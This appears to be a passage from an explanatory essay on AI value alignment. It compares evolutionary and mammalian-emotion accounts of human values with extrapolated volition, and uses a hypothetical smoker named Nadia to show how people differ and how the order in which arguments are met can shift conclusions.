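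The best argument for the proposal is that it turns a philosophical question into a scientific one, without requiring a solution to the problem of consciousness or a theory of what is truly good. It also explains why people make mistakes, since adaptations to life on the savannah can work badly in a modern city. Dearnaley admits that the field is immature and that many of its hypotheses are plausible but untested. He offers a definition for researchers to work towards rather than a finished list of values.

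He doesn't claim that evolution gave us a complete ranking of outcomes. Our shared intuitions rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others open. For example, they put human extinction below both a society with more individual freedom and one with more social cohesion, but don't rank those two societies against each other. A machine could score extinction, the freer society and the more cohesive society 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 2 and 1, and both sets of scores would be compatible with human values in his sense. Scores of 3, 1 and 2 would be incompatible because they put extinction above both societies.

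The main objection is that people don't want to keep everything they evolved to want. One commenter argued that ambition, dominance and favouring one's own tribe are as much a part of our evolved psychology as fairness, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answers that fairness applies to every member of a society, and that a world connected by trade is one society. But many people don't regard it as one. Our taste for sugar and fat, which now gives people diabetes, raises the same difficulty. When an evolved preference harms us and there is no easy fix, Dearnaley says we may have to ask what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Nadia's craving is such a case, so for her the proposal leads back to extrapolated volition.

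Dearnaley holds that a mind matters morally if it evolved, because we could form a society with it. An artificial mind that people designed to serve them would have no such standing. Hedonists will object to excluding such a mind if it can suffer.

Sarma and Hay (2016) make a more modest proposal in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They would give a machine a first guess about what people value and let it learn the rest by observation. They divide human values into what we share with other mammals, what human thought adds, and what thousands of years of culture have added to both. The first guess covers the part we share with other mammals. It is a list of seven emotional systems from a book by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mostly on old regions deep in the brain, which vary less between species than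 the cortex does.

Their proposal addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by giving the machine an assumption to start from. A household robot with information only about nutrition might cook the family's cat. A robot that started from the assumption that mammals form attachments would need far fewer examples to infer why the family keeps the cat. This assumption also comes from evidence about many species, so it is less likely to reflect the opinions of one culture.

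But the list includes no rule for settling conflicts between the systems. Seeking leads Nadia to the cigarette, while fear of cancer and care for her daughter lead her away from it. The list also includes rage, which few people would want a machine to promote. Sarma and Hay leave open how much of the cultural part a machine would keep, and suggest that some of it might disappear once the machine had solved the problems that produced it. Many people would consider their religion or language too important to treat as a solution to an old problem.

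*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the fact that living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves. Natural selection would eventually eliminate an animal that ate poisonous berries, but an animal with a sense of taste spits out a bitter berry before it is poisoned. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. Pain is one of them. Later selectors detect danger sooner, so a person who sees a thorn bush can avoid it without first being scratched. Hunger, curiosity, attachment and social norms are also vicarious selectors, and Heylighen thinks nothing in the brain combines them all into a single score.

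This is the strongest of the three reasons to expect any simple target to fail. Even a shopper has to balance price, safety, beauty and many other criteria, and couldn't say whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or one and a half times. If a choice involved 24 criteria, each either met or not, there would be nearly 17 million combinations to rank. Heylighen also thinks people are unaware of most of their values, so nobody could write them all down. A machine told to maximise pleasure would therefore follow one proxy and ignore the others that normally correct it.

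Heylighen's account explains where values come from better than it identifies which of them to follow. A sweet taste can lead an animal to poisonous fruit, and he says natural selection removes animals that systematically make such mistakes. But smoking mostly kills people after they have had children, so selection has little chance to correct it. The account also seems wrong to tie the importance of pain to its role as a warning of injury. Some people feel severe pain in a limb they have lost. This pain is a false alarm, but a doctor still has good reason to treat it, and the hedonist can explain why more easily than Heylighen can.

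### Differences between people

Nadia's colleague Omar also smokes but doesn't want to stop. He has read the same leaflets and says he would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years. Their innate drives are presumably much the same, so a target based on those drives would treat them alike, while a target based on endorsement would help Nadia quit and leave Omar alone.

Sarma and Hay hope that many disagreements are less deep than they look. They borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between a position, which is what someone asks for, and the value behind it. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian because of the noodles, a Thai restaurant could suit both. A very capable machine might find similar solutions to conflicts that seem hopeless to us.

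Some conflicts remain even when the underlying value is the same. If Nadia and Omar both want to be the most respected person in the office, they can't both succeed. People also differ about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A machine that learned to recognise irrationality from one group would correct the other group's values by the first group's standards.

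### The order in which arguments are met

Even one person's extrapolated values may not be definite. An early critic of Yudkowsky's proposal objected that the arguments people come to trust can depend on which ones they hear first, and even on their mood at the time.

If Nadia first hears Müller's argument that only feelings are certainly good or bad, and accepts it, she may regard her later sympathy for Phoebe's refusal of the machine as one more error. If she hears about Phoebe first, she may decide that contact with reality matters to her, and take Müller's conclusion as evidence that his argument contains a mistake. The order in which she hears the same two arguments may therefore change what she concludes, and ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

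Some evidence suggests that people's judgements shift in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for the other side. These experiments tested brief judgements, and years of reflection might undo such effects. But reflection could also make them worse, if each conclusion affects which arguments a person finds convincing next.

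Yudkowsky answers that the machine should act only where the results agree. It could run the extrapolation in thousands of different orders. It could safely help Nadia quit if she still wanted to in 98% of them, but it should leave the question of hedonism to her if she became a hedonist in 55%. He meant his term "spread" to cover this kind of uncertainty. Others have argued that disagreement between the runs needn't be a disaster, because a result picked at random from many careful extrapolations could still be far better than what people have now.

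Both answers need a fair sample of extrapolations, so someone has to choose which arguments Nadia hears, who presents them, how long she has to think, and how much cleverer she becomes. There is no standard way to make a person cleverer, and different ways might lead to different values. Dearnaley suggests extrapolating people only by a certain distance, without waiting for the process to converge. That would reduce the effect of these choices, since Nadia's values have less chance to diverge in a month of thought than in a thousand years. A short extrapolation would probably settle whether she wants help with smoking, but would be much less likely to settle whether pleasure is the only thing she values.
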